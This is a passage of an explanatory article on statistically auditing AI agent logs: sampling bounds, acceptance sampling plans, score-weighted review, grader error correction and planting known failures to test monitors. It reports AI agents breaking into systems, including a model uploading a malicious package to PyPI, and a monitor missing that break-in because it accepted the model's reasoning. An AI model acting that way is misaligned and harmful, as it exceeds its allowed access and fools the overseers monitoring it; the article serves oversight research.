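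The two results support opposite conclusions only when the higher rate is below about 1 in 375. Below about 1 in 750, the harmful answer is stronger evidence than the clean result, and at 1 in 100,000 it provides 266 times as much evidence. For the rarest failures, an auditor should give one confirmed case far more weight than a clean sample of this size.

All these figures assume that the trials are approximately independent, so they are too optimistic for a test set built from a few templates. They also apply only to the kind of prompts in the test, which may differ from what users ask. Kaur found that, by one measure of similarity, prompts in AdvBench and another public set, HarmBench, resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user requests. A random sample from the log avoids this problem for the month it covers, but users may ask for other things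 the next month.

### Looking where failures are more common

Since the sample size is about 3/p, an auditor who can't do more reviews can try to raise p by sampling from a group in which failures are more common. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* applies this approach to software that should fail less than once in a billion runs. Showing this by sampling alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. Instead, an automatic analysis first proves that the program handles most inputs correctly, and the tester samples only from the rest. If those remaining inputs make up 1% of normal use, the tester needs a hundredth as many runs.

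Nobody can prove much about what a language model will write, but an auditor can use records of its permissions to rule out some runs. Suppose access records show that 1,900,000 of the month's 2,000,000 runs had no connection to any outside system. All 20 break-ins must then be among the other 100,000, and the auditor needs about 13,900 reviews, instead of 278,000, for a 95% chance of catching at least one. That is still more than four months' review budget, and the estimate is only as reliable as the access records.

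More often the auditor has only a hint of where the failures are. This matters for Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits, which fail a piece of AI-assisted work if it has an important part that nobody responsible for it can explain to the auditor. Their paper calculates how many audits it takes to find at least one failure, assuming that auditors pick work at random and failures are independent.

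| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter looks modest. It suits the authors' main worry, a general loss of understanding across an organisation, because that would produce a high failure rate. But if only 5% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure, and at 1% the chance is 16%. The auditors can't easily do many more, because each audit means studying the code and experiments and then questioning the researchers for perhaps an hour and a half.

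For this reason Bodkin and colleagues would rely on risk cues when the failure rate is low, such as automated measures that suggest people barely reviewed the work. If the cues pick out a group in which 25% of the work would fail, the auditor needs 17 audits instead of 90. If the cues are poor, the auditor gains nothing and may not notice. Even 17 passes in a row from a random selection leave the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 16%, so the organisation could still have a lot of work that nobody understands.

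### Several kinds of failure at once

An auditor usually looks for more than one kind of failure. Suppose there are 20 kinds, and the auditor reports a separate 95% bound for each one that did not turn up. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so if the kinds occur independently, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 64%. Lonkar likewise notes that when software must read amounts, dates and account numbers correctly, separate 95% bounds on each type of error do not give 95% confidence overall.

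The standard remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, is to divide the permitted 5% among the kinds. With M kinds of failure, each bound becomes approximately

ln(M/α) / n

If 3,000 reviews of randomly sampled items find no failures of one kind, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on that kind's failure rate at about 1 in 1,000. A bound that must hold for every kind at once is higher, about 1 in 500 for 20 kinds and 1 in 400 for 100. Keeping it at 1 in 1,000 for 20 kinds would take about 6,000 reviews.

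Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* that an auditor can't tighten the bound by counting only the kinds of failure that did not appear in the sample. This breaks the guarantee, because the same data would both choose the kinds and test them. They offer a valid method that gives a tighter bound when many of the kinds have already appeared. But they also prove that no method that works for every set of failure rates can do much better than ln(K/α)/n, where K is the number of kinds that did not appear.

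Colombi and colleagues show that if there is no limit to the number of kinds of failure, no useful bound can depend on the sample size alone. An auditor who wants a bound on failures that nobody has thought to list therefore has to use the pattern of failures in the sample too, and assume that the rates of all the kinds add up to a finite total.

An auditor who can list the kinds of failure can sometimes avoid the correction by deciding in advance to treat several kinds as one. If the 20 kinds are all catastrophic, the auditor can define a failure as any of them. A sample with no failures then gives a bound of 3/n on their combined rate, and therefore on each separate rate. But if the sample contains even one failure of any of the 20 kinds, the auditor loses the bound for all of them.

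## Accepting or rejecting a batch from a sample

Suppose the company in the running example wants to train its next agent on recordings of past runs, which it collects in batches of 3,000. The auditor needs a rule that usually accepts good batches and usually rejects bad ones.

The simplest such rule is a *single sampling plan*, in which the auditor checks a random sample of n items and accepts the batch if at most c of them fail. In Dodge and Romig's plan, for example, n is 170 pieces and c is two defects.

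### Finding the smallest plan

To choose n and c, the company must first set two failure rates. The *acceptance quality limit* (AQL) is the worst long-run failure rate it will routinely accept. The *rejectable rate* is a higher rate, at which a batch should rarely pass. Both are commercial decisions that depend on how much harm a failure does. For example, *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post, suggests an AQL of 4% for cosmetic faults in generated documentation but 0.1% for wrong refund decisions.

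Because a sample may not reflect the whole batch, the company also has to choose how often it will tolerate a wrong decision. The *producer's risk*, α, is the chance of rejecting a batch whose failure rate is at the AQL. The *consumer's risk*, β, is the chance of accepting a batch whose failure rate is at the rejectable rate. The usual values are 5% for α and 10% for β, according to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*.

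If X is the number of failures in the sample, the plan must satisfy two conditions:

P(X ≤ c) ≥ 1 − α at the AQL

P(X ≤ c) ≤ β at the rejectable rate

When the batch is much larger than the sample, the chance of finding c or fewer failures at a failure rate of p is

P(X ≤ c) = Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to i = c

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs from n. With c = 0, this reduces to (1 − p)^n, the chance of a clean sample. If the sample is more than about a tenth of the batch, the auditor should use the exact formula for sampling without repeats.

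*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for the smallest plan. The search starts with c = 0 and looks for a sample size that meets both conditions. If there is none, it raises c by one and tries again. The table shows the search for an AQL of 1%, a rejectable rate of 5% and the usual risks.

| c | Largest n at which 95% of batches with a 1% failure rate pass | Smallest n at which no more than 10% of batches with a 5% failure rate pass |
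|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 1 | 35 | 77 |
| 2 | 82 | 105 |
| 3 | 137 | 132 |

With c = 0, the auditor can read at most 5 runs without rejecting too many good batches, but needs to read at least 45 to reject enough bad ones. With c = 3, any sample of 132 to 137 runs meets both conditions, so the smallest plan is n = 132 and c = 3.

The required sample grows quickly as the AQL and the rejectable rate get closer together. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example with batches of 500, an AQL of 5% and a consumer's risk of 20%. Lowering the rejectable rate from 15% to 8% raises the sample from 51 items to 226, nearly half the batch.

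### A plan from the standard tables

Inspectors can look up a plan in the tables of the US military's standard 105 or its civilian successors instead of calculating one. The latest edition of the international successor, ISO 2859-1, is *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026).

To use the tables, the auditor needs the AQL, the batch size and an *inspection level*, which determines the sample size for a given batch size. For batches of 1,201 to 3,200, QCADVISOR's *Sample Size Table (ISO 2859-1)* (2023) lists a sample of 50 at level I, 125 at level II (the normal choice) and 200 at level III. At level II and an AQL of 1%, the acceptance number is c = 3, which is nearly the same plan as the search produced.

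Here are some points on the operating characteristic curve for n = 125 and c = 3, with the chance of a clean sample.

| Failure rate | Chance that the batch passes | Chance that the sample is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99.99% | 88% |
| 0.5% | 99.6% | 53% |
| 1% | 96% | 28% |
| 2% | 76% | 8% |
| 3% | 48% | 2% |
| 5% | 12% | 0.2% |

A plan with an AQL of 1% can still accept batches with higher failure rates. Batches at 2% pass three times out of four, and the failure rate must reach about 5.3% before the chance of passing falls to one in ten. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last military edition, warns that the AQL alone does not reveal the risks for individual batches and refers users to the curve. The 2026 ISO edition explains how to calculate the curves but no longer prints them, so an auditor who only looks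 up n and c may never see how likely the plan is to accept a bad batch.

The consumer's risk, which is the chance that a bad batch passes, is also easy to misread as the chance that an accepted batch is bad. Klie and colleagues make this mistake when they use β as a probability about accepted batches. Suppose nine batches in ten are bad, with a 5% failure rate, and the rest have a 1% failure rate. Each bad batch has only a 12% chance of passing, but 54% of the accepted batches will be bad because most batches were bad to begin with.

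In these tables, the sample size grows much more slowly than the batch size. If the auditor in the running example divided the month's 2,000,000 runs into batches of 3,000, the plan would require about 83,000 reviews. With two batches of 1,000,000, the auditor would need 1,250 reviews from each, or 2,500 in all, which is within the budget. The larger sample also separates good batches from bad ones more reliably. At an AQL of 1%, the acceptance number is 21, and a batch with a 2% failure rate passes about a quarter of the time.

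However, a batch covering half a month may mix several versions of the agent. Tianpan.co suggests much smaller batches, such as a day's 500 summaries of support tickets.

### Stopping early

When a batch is very good or very bad, a few dozen runs are often enough to tell. In a *double sampling plan*, the inspector therefore draws a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. For batches of 1,000, *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a single plan with n = 134 and c = 3 to a double plan that begins with 88 items. The inspector accepts the batch if at most one of the 88 fails and rejects it if four or more fail. If two or three fail, the inspector draws another 88 and accepts the batch if the two samples together contain at most four failures.

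Under either plan, a batch with a 5% failure rate has just under an 8% chance of passing. But when the failure rate is 1%, the inspector can stop after the first 88 items about four times in five, and so inspects about 106 items on average instead of 134. *Multiple sampling plans* add more stages, with up to six samples of 46 in the chapter's example. These plans are harder to administer and work poorly when each result takes days, as with tests for bacteria in food.

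In a *sequential plan*, the auditor decides after every run whether to accept, reject or continue. The usual method is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which tracks how many times more likely the results so far are at one failure rate than at another. With an AQL of 1% and a rejectable rate of 5%, as before, a failure is five times as likely at 5% as at 1%, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 5. A clean run is slightly less likely at 5%, so each clean run multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The ratio starts at 1. The auditor rejects the batch if the ratio rises to (1 − β)/α, which is 18, and accepts it if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), which is about 0.105.

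If no failures turn up, the auditor can accept the batch after 55 runs, compared with 132 under the single plan. Each failure postpones acceptance by about 40 runs, and two failures in the first nine runs are enough to reject the batch.

If the true rate is between 1% and 5%, the ratio can stay between the limits for a long time. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend that the auditor stop after reading as many runs as the single plan would require, then use that plan's acceptance number to decide.

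### Inspecting a series of batches

The Department of Defense intended its tables mainly for a continuing series of batches, in which the results for earlier batches affect how strictly inspectors treat later ones. Under the 1989 rules, inspectors begin with *normal inspection* and switch to *tightened inspection* if two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail. For batches of 3,000 and an AQL of 1%, an auditor using tightened inspection would still read 125 runs but allow only two failures instead of three. Inspectors return to normal inspection after five consecutive batches pass.

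If ten batches in a row have passed with few failures in total, and production is steady, inspectors may switch to *reduced inspection*, which would cut the sample from 125 to 50. The 2026 ISO edition adds a procedure for skipping some randomly chosen batches from a consistently good producer. If five batches failed during tightened inspection, the Department of Defense required inspectors to stop using the tables until the supplier had fixed the problem.

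*Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a formula for the long-run effect of switching between normal and tightened inspection. With the plan above, switching has almost no effect on a process at a steady 1%, which still has about 96% of its batches accepted. For a process at 2%, switching lowers acceptance from 76% under normal inspection alone to 58%. The chapter also describes a switching scheme for batches of 151 to 280 that needs a sample of 50 or 80 each time, whereas a single plan with the same curve would need 233.

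These rules don't help an auditor who has only one batch, such as the test results for a new version of an agent. For a single batch, the Department of Defense advised choosing a plan by the worst failure rate the buyer would want to let through and the chance of letting it through. A separate part of the ISO standard, ISO (2020), covers isolated batches. An auditor who used n = 125 and c = 3 for a single release should describe the plan as one that rejects 90% of batches with a 5.3% failure rate, and not mention the AQL of 1%.

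### Inspecting all of a rejected batch

When the auditor rejects a batch of training recordings, the company need not throw it away. Reviewers can read all of it and replace the failures with good recordings. Over many batches, the average failure rate after this treatment is

P × p × (N − n) / N

where p is the original failure rate, P is the chance that a batch passes, and N is the batch size. Good batches contribute few failures because they had few to begin with. Very bad batches contribute few because reviewers catch and clean most of them. The worst case is in between. For the example plan it comes at an original rate of about 2.3%, and leaves an average of about 1.5%. So the company can be confident that the recordings it uses will average no more than 1.5% failures in the long run, provided that reviewers recognise every failure.

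The number of runs reviewers must read depends heavily on the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1%, they read an average of about 230 runs per batch, including the full inspections. At 5%, they read about 2,640, so it would be simpler to read everything from the start.

Full inspection suits training data because the company can still change it. If an agent has already deleted a customer's files, reading the rest of the batch only helps the company find other customers to contact.

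### Rare failures and separate classes

A plan with an AQL of 1% is nearly useless for finding the serious failures in the running example. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 3,000 contains about three of them, and the sample of 125 has an 88% chance of missing them all. Even if all three turned up in the sample, the auditor would accept the batch, because the plan allows three failures. At this failure rate, the auditor would reject about 1 batch in 114,000 on average.

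This is a fair criticism of how people use such plans, but the plan itself is working as intended. If the company sets its AQL at 1%, a process that fails 1 time in 1,000 fails a tenth as often as the company allows, and the auditor should accept its batches. ISO says these schemes are meant to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer to keep its average quality at least as good as the AQL. They are also meant to limit the buyer's risk from an occasional poor batch, but neither purpose has much to do with finding individual failures.

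Using one AQL for failures that do very different amounts of harm is a mistake. A writer in the trade magazine Quality Digest gives ammunition as an example. At an AQL of 1%, an accepted box would contain about five bad rounds, any one of which could endanger the soldier who fired it.

Industry deals with this by dividing defects into classes. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) defines a *critical defect* as one likely to make a product unsafe for people or to prevent a major item, such as an aircraft, from performing its function. A *major defect* is likely to cause some other failure or make the product much less usable, and a *minor defect* has little effect on use. Each class can have its own AQL. The buyer may require the supplier to inspect every unit for critical defects, and may reject a batch for a single critical defect.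 The 2026 ISO edition also has a special clause for critical classes.

In the running example, the company could keep its AQL of 1% for minor failures and set one of 0.1% for serious ones. The table still gives a sample of 125, but with c = 0, so the auditor would reject the batch after finding a single serious failure. This rule is stricter, but the auditor is no more likely to find a serious failure than before, because the sample is the same 125 runs. A batch with three serious failures still passes 88% of the time.

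Some standards allow no failures in the sample for any class. The Department of Defense issued *MIL-STD-1916* in 1996, and all its pass-or-fail plans have c = 0. A single defect leads to withheld acceptance and corrective action. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that organisations committed to continuous improvement did not want plans that tolerate some defects. This policy makes sense for severe failures, because each one the auditor finds leads to an investigation. It has a drawback when failures are common and mild. With n = 125 and c = 0, the auditor would reject 72% of batches with a 1% failure rate.

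Whatever the acceptance number, an auditor who wants to be confident of finding rare failures has to read many more runs. By the formula for a finite log, the auditor would have to review about 1,900 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of three failing runs in a batch of 3,000. That is 63% of the batch and about 15 times the sample in the table. At ten minutes a run, the review would take one person about eight weeks.

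The catastrophic failures are too rare for the tables. The lowest AQL in the 1989 edition is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, and the Department of Defense said that the plans were unsuitable for quality levels measured in parts per million. The catastrophic rate is 1 in 100,000, or ten per million. Even the plan for an AQL of 0.01%, which takes a sample of 1,250 and allows no failures, would pass about 99% of batches at that rate. Inspectors can use smaller samples if they can measure a quantity instead of only passing or failing each item, but this requires a score that reliably tracks the failure. Otherwise, the best fit is the 1963 rule for critical defects, which is to inspect every unit, and at 2,000,000 runs a month the inspection would have to be automated.

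### Using acceptance plans on labels and AI outputs

Klie and colleagues, at TU Darmstadt and Apple, proposed acceptance sampling for labelled data and believed they were the first to do so. In their setting, annotators label texts in batches, and an expert checks a sample of the labels before the project continues. Estimating the error rate, the usual alternative, takes a large sample. With a sample of 100 labels and a true error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

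They compared the two approaches for batches of 1,000 labels under strict and relaxed requirements.

| Setting | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| AQL | 1% | 2% |
| Rejectable rate | 3% | 5% |
| Producer's risk | 1% | 5% |
| Consumer's risk | 10% | 20% |
| Margin of error for the estimate | 1 point | 2 points |

They found that the best acceptance plan, a sequential plan with a maximum sample size, needed up to about 50% fewer checks than estimation. They also simulated inspections of two public datasets whose error rates other researchers had worked out. CoNLL 2003, a dataset for finding names in text, has errors in 6.4% of its sentences. In IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, about 2% of the labels are wrong. The next table shows the average number of checks. For estimation, the lower figure assumes the researcher expects an error rate at the AQL, and the higher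 figure assumes they expect the rejectable rate.

| Dataset and setting | Estimating the error rate | Single plan | Sequential plan with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003, strict | 803–1,389 | 585 | 92 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 288–443 | 278 | 98 |
| IMDB, strict | 992–1,993 | 682 | 462 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 260–501 | 305 | 155 |

The number of checks saved depends on the error rate. CoNLL 2003's error rate is well above both rejectable rates, so the sequential plan can reject it after fewer than 100 checks. Under the strict setting, IMDB's error rate falls between the AQL of 1% and the rejectable rate of 3%, and the sequential plan takes 462 checks to reach decisions that Klie and colleagues call inconclusive. Single plans save much less. For IMDB under the relaxed setting, the single plan takes 305 checks, more than the 260 for the estimate with the smaller sample.

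The two methods are also not fully comparable. In the relaxed setting, an estimate of 3.5% with a margin of 2 points would be compatible with true error rates of both 2% and 5%, so estimation with that margin can't always separate acceptable batches from unacceptable ones. But estimation tells the researcher roughly how many labels are wrong. After 92 checks of CoNLL 2003, the researcher would know that the dataset had failed but have only a vague idea of its error rate.

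Klie and colleagues obtained these results from calculations and simulations, and recommended trying the methods in real annotation projects. They assumed that errors were independent, so they counted whole sentences rather than single names in CoNLL 2003. They studied error rates of 1% to 6%, which are typical of human labels, so the savings don't carry over to failure rates of 1 in 1,000 or lower.

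Few published sources seem to apply acceptance plans to AI-produced labels or outputs, apart from proposals such as tianpan.co's. The closest examples use only part of the method. *LLM_annotate* (2026), a software package for labeling the traits of fictional characters with language models, has a person check 100 random labels. In its example, 95% were correct, with an interval of 89% to 98%. The check gives an estimate but no rule for accepting or rejecting the labels, and it leaves out anything the model failed to label.

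In *Introducing QC Sampling for AI Training Data Quality*, the data-labelling company DataForce announces a service that passes or fails a batch. Customers choose a confidence level, a margin of error and a quality threshold, and the system calculates the sample size. These choices don't directly set the producer's and consumer's risks. If the system only compares the sample's error rate with the threshold, a batch exactly at the threshold will pass about half the time. A customer who wants to know how often bad batches get through should ask for the operating characteristic curve.

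Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, apply sequential decisions to single labels instead of batches. After each check by a person or a model, their system can accept the label, ask for another check, obtain a new label, send the case for a final decision, or leave it unresolved. Their main concern is judges that share a bias. Suppose the longer of two answers is wrongly labelled as better. Two AI judges that favour long answers will both approve that label. Yang and colleagues prove that a method which treats such approvals as independent can assign arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong label.

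Their remedy is to track two explanations for agreement, that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias, and to seek a new label when further checks can't tell them apart. In experiments where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this lowered the expected cost of errors and checking by a modest 4.65% on average, compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. Shared bias affects batch plans too. If a company has two copies of the same model grade every sampled run, the second copy will probably miss many of the failures the first misses, and more bad batches will pass than the operating characteristic curve predicts.

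## Screening whole logs with automated graders

An auditor can inspect every run automatically with a keyword search, a small classifier or a language model given written instructions. Any of these will flag some good runs and miss some bad ones, so people still have to read a sample to estimate how often each error occurs.

### Scoring every run and sampling by score

In a two-stage audit, a grader that uses little compute first scores every run, giving higher scores to runs that look more like failures. The auditor then draws runs at random for human review, with high-scoring runs more likely to be drawn. Stratified sampling with a different rate for each group is a coarser version of this method.

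To recover the true rate, the auditor weights each reviewed run by one over its selection probability. If π is that probability, then

estimated failures in the log = sum of 1/π over the failures that reviewers find

A failing run that had a 1 in 10 chance of selection therefore counts as ten failures if the auditor draws it. That happens one time in ten, so on average the run adds exactly 1 to the total. This works for any selection probability above zero. Inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it.

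Suppose the grader gives high scores to 20,000 of the month's runs, including 1,500 of the 2,000 serious failures. The auditor can divide the 3,000 reviews between the high-scoring runs and the rest in several ways.

| Reviews of high-scoring runs and of the rest | Serious failures the auditor can expect to find | Typical error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of the whole log | 3 | 1,150 |
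| 2,000 and 1,000 | 150 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 76 | 720 |
| 430 and 2,570 | 33 | 670 |

The first split finds fifty times as many failures as a simple random sample, but its estimate is only slightly better because the sample rarely includes any of the 500 failures with low scores. In 78% of months it contains none of them, and the auditor estimates a total of about 1,500. In most of the other months it contains one, which counts as 1,980 failures and raises the estimate to about 3,500. The estimates average 2,000, but hardly any are close to that. An auditor should therefore read mostly high-scoring runs to find examples, but mostly low-scoring runs to estimate the rate.

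### Measuring forbidden content at Pinterest

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses score-weighted sampling to estimate *prevalence*, the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. Content with more views therefore counts for more. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for more than a year.

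Pinterest already has models that enforce its rules, and these supply a risk score s for each item. If C is the number of views, the item's weight in the draw is

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

and its chance of selection on each draw, p, is w divided by the total weight of all items. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores count. With both at 1, an item with twice the views or twice the score is about twice as likely to enter the sample, and with γ at 0 the scores have no effect. The small constant ε keeps every chance above zero. Items without a score get the day's median, so new material stays in the draw.

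A computer can draw the sample in a single pass, without holding the whole list in memory. It gives each item a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −ln(U)/w, and keeps the items with the smallest results. The prevalence estimate is then approximately

Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p)

where Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over the sample. Because the system also stores how each item's views divide among countries and parts of the site, one sample gives a separate rate for each. The auditor of an agent log could get rates for each model version or group of customers in the same way.

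In three policy areas, adding the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8, compared with sampling by views alone. The precision of the estimates improves by less. When violations are rare, the margin of error shrinks by at most the square root of each factor, which is 2.4 to 3.4 here. It shrinks by less if some violations have low scores, as the table of splits shows.

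Dobi and colleagues also report an *effective sample size*, which falls when the weights in a sample are very unequal. This measure can mislead when failures are rare, because it does not depend on where the failures are. For the split of 2,000 and 1,000 reviews, it equals about 1,020 independent reviews, although that split is slightly more precise than 3,000 random reviews. An auditor should instead judge a design by the width of its confidence interval.

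At Pinterest, a language model that can read images labels the sample, at about 5% of the cost of human labels. Specialists write a *gold set* of correct labels, which the model must match well enough before a new measurement starts. People then check a random part of each day's labels. On gold sets, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy. This is reassuring, but we can't work out from overall accuracy how many false alarms to expect when violations are rare.

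For these policy areas, Dobi and colleagues use 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day and can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. Their formulas imply that each day's sample must be as informative as an ordinary random sample with roughly 500 to 900 violations. The auditor in the running example can expect three serious failures in a month's random sample, which is far too few for this kind of monitoring, so the auditor would need a machine to do the labelling.

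More labels would not always help Pinterest either. In many policy areas, measured prevalence varies from day to day less because of sampling error than because of unclear cases, differing readings of the policy and changes in what users post. Measured prevalence also correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, which supports measuring it separately from those reports.

### What grader mistakes do to the count

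Suppose serious failures occur in 1 run in 1,000, and a grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other runs.

| | Serious failures | Other runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 19,980 | 21,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 1,978,020 | 1,978,220 |

Only about 8% of the flags are correct. Using the share of flagged runs as the failure rate would give nearly 1.1%, about 11 times the true rate. For half the flags to be correct, the grader could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of runs without a failure. If a grader for catastrophic failures had the same error rates, only about 1 in 1,100 of its flags would be correct.

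A grader can catch every failure and still be of little use if it flags too much else. When Anthropic tested its classifiers for hacking on the records of its three main break-ins, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each, including many from before the model had reached the public internet. The company doesn't run these classifiers in its hacking exercises because they would flag so much of the intended work.

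If the auditor knows how often a grader is wrong, there is a correction, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978. Let r be the share of failures that the grader catches, f the share of good runs that it wrongly flags, and q the share of all runs that it flags. If θ is the true failure rate, then q = rθ + f(1 − θ), which rearranges to

θ = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, q is 1.089%, so θ is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.1%.

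Reviewers label a set of runs without seeing the grader's verdicts. The auditor uses these labels to estimate r, the share of failures the grader caught, and f, the share of good runs it flagged. Rare failures require many labels because a small error in f causes a large error in the corrected failure rate. If the auditor estimated f at 0.9% when it was really 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, more than double the true rate. If the estimate were 1.1%, the corrected rate would be negative. With 3,000 labelled good runs, the typical error in f is 0.18 percentage points, which gives the corrected rate a typical error of about twice the true rate. Reducing the 95% margin to half the failure rate would take about 190,000 labels.

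Estimating r is harder still because it requires known failures. Even if reviewers had 100 of them and the grader caught 90, the true r could be between about 82% and 95%. Finding 100 serious failures by random review would take about 100,000 reviews. The auditor can't take the known failures from the flagged runs, because the grader caught all of those.

It is usually better to estimate the number of failures without f, so that the result doesn't depend on an assumption about false alarms. If people read 1,000 of the 21,780 flagged runs, they will find about 83 serious failures. The auditor can then estimate that the flagged runs contain about 1,800, give or take 360. This estimate leaves out the 200 failures that the grader missed.

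Dobi and colleagues give the Rogan–Gladen formula but prefer to leave their main figures uncorrected and watch r and f for changes. This is reasonable for following a trend, but false alarms make real changes look smaller. With r at 90% and f at 0.1%, if the true rate halved from 0.1% to 0.05%, the uncorrected rate would fall by only 24%.

The formula also assumes that the grader catches all types of failure at the same rate. One exception is the break-in that Anthropic's monitor would have missed because it accepted the model's reasoning. In that run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the written reasoning. A grader's average r may therefore be a poor guide to how often it catches failures in which the model has convinced itself that it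 is doing nothing wrong.

### Grading without true labels

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a limit on what a company can learn about a model's *calibration error* by asking a second model how reliable the first one is instead of using human labels. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct, for example.

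The proof compares two cases that look identical without labels. In both, a model gives the same answers to the same questions with complete confidence. Its calibration error is 0 if all the answers are right and 1 if all are wrong. A method that uses only the questions, answers and confidence levels must give the same estimate in both cases, so it will be off by at least a half in one of them. Using a more capable judge or querying it more often doesn't help. The same problem arises with smaller errors. No such method can distinguish a perfectly calibrated model from one with a calibration error of 0.1, so it will be off by at least 0.05 for one of the two.

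This worst-case result concerns calibration error, not failure rates, and it doesn't show that AI graders are uninformative. In Wang's tests of three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.95. Confidence was less strongly correlated with the size of the calibration gap, at 0.39 to 0.53. Wang describes these correlations as near zero because two of the three were not statistically significant. That seems too strong, since a correlation of 0.5 that fails a significance test is more a sign of too few data points than of no relationship.

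If a grader flags 2,000 runs in an audit and nobody reads any runs, the flags could all be right or all be wrong, and the unflagged runs could contain any number of failures. The auditor can assume that the grader performs as well as it did elsewhere, but the evidence for that has to come from labelled runs.

Wang also finds that an auditor can achieve a lower error with the same number of labels by using earlier results to choose which cases to label. The smallest achievable error then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels, instead of roughly the cube root.

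### Failures among the unflagged runs

Suppose the company in the running example has a much better screen for catastrophic failures. It catches 16 of the month's 20 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other runs. It flags about 2,016 runs in total, and fewer than 1 in 100 of them are catastrophic, but reviewers can read them all and confirm the 16.

About 980 reviews are left for the 1,998,000 unflagged runs, four of which are catastrophic. A random sample of 980 will almost certainly include none of them. By the rule of three, the auditor can then say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1 in 330 unflagged runs is catastrophic, which still allows for about 6,100 missed failures.

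A random sample of 3,000 runs from the whole log, if none were catastrophic, would have given an upper bound of 2,000 catastrophic runs in total. The screen found most of the catastrophic runs, but confirming them took two thirds of the reviews, so the auditor can prove less about the total.

The auditor can reduce false alarms by putting a second, more careful grader between the screen and the reviewers. If it dismissed nine tenths of the false alarms and kept all 16 real failures, about 2,800 reviews would be left for the rest of the log, and the bound would fall to about 2,150. But each extra stage may also dismiss real failures, and however the auditor divides the 3,000 reviews, the bound can't fall much below 2,000 without more information about the runs.

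Access records can provide that knowledge. If they again narrow the possible break-ins to 100,000 runs, a clean sample of 980 from the unflagged part of that group reduces the bound to about 300.

#### Sampling the unflagged runs by score

The screen's scores may show which unflagged runs are most suspicious. Suppose the auditor reviews 500 of the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged runs and about 480 of the remaining 1.9 million. If the scores are informative, the auditor is more likely to find a missed failure this way than by drawing the same number of reviews at random from all unflagged runs.

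But if neither sample contains a failure, the bound gets worse. All the missed failures might have low scores, and the auditor has reviewed only 480 of the low-scoring runs, so nearly 12,000 missed failures remain possible. Sampling by score tightens the bound only if the auditor can justify an assumption about the scores. If at least three quarters of missed failures are among the 100,000 highest-scoring runs, the same result reduces the bound to about 790. Under that assumption, finding no failures in 980 reviews of the top group would reduce it to about 400.

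The auditor could test that assumption by checking what scores the screen gave to failures found in other ways, such as through customer complaints.

#### Planting known failures

The auditor can also plant failures in the log and see how many the screen catches. Staff might edit ordinary runs to include a break-in, or use real break-ins from tests. They add these to the log before the screen runs, without telling the reviewers, and remove them before calculating any failure rates.

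Suppose the auditor plants 100 invented failures and the screen catches 80. Dividing the 16 real failures it caught by 0.8 gives an estimate of 20 in all. After allowing for chance in both the test and the real log, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the log contains no more than 30 catastrophic runs, of which the screen missed at most 14. This is far below the earlier limit of 6,100, and it took only 100 invented runs to establish.

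The bound of 14 is reliable only to the extent that the planted failures resemble real ones. The people who write the planted runs may imagine break-ins the same way as the people who designed the screen, in which case the screen will catch a larger share of planted break-ins than of real ones. The planted runs should include hard cases, such as runs in which the agent argues convincingly that the target is part of an exercise. Random review still provides the only bound on kinds of break-in that nobody thought to plant.

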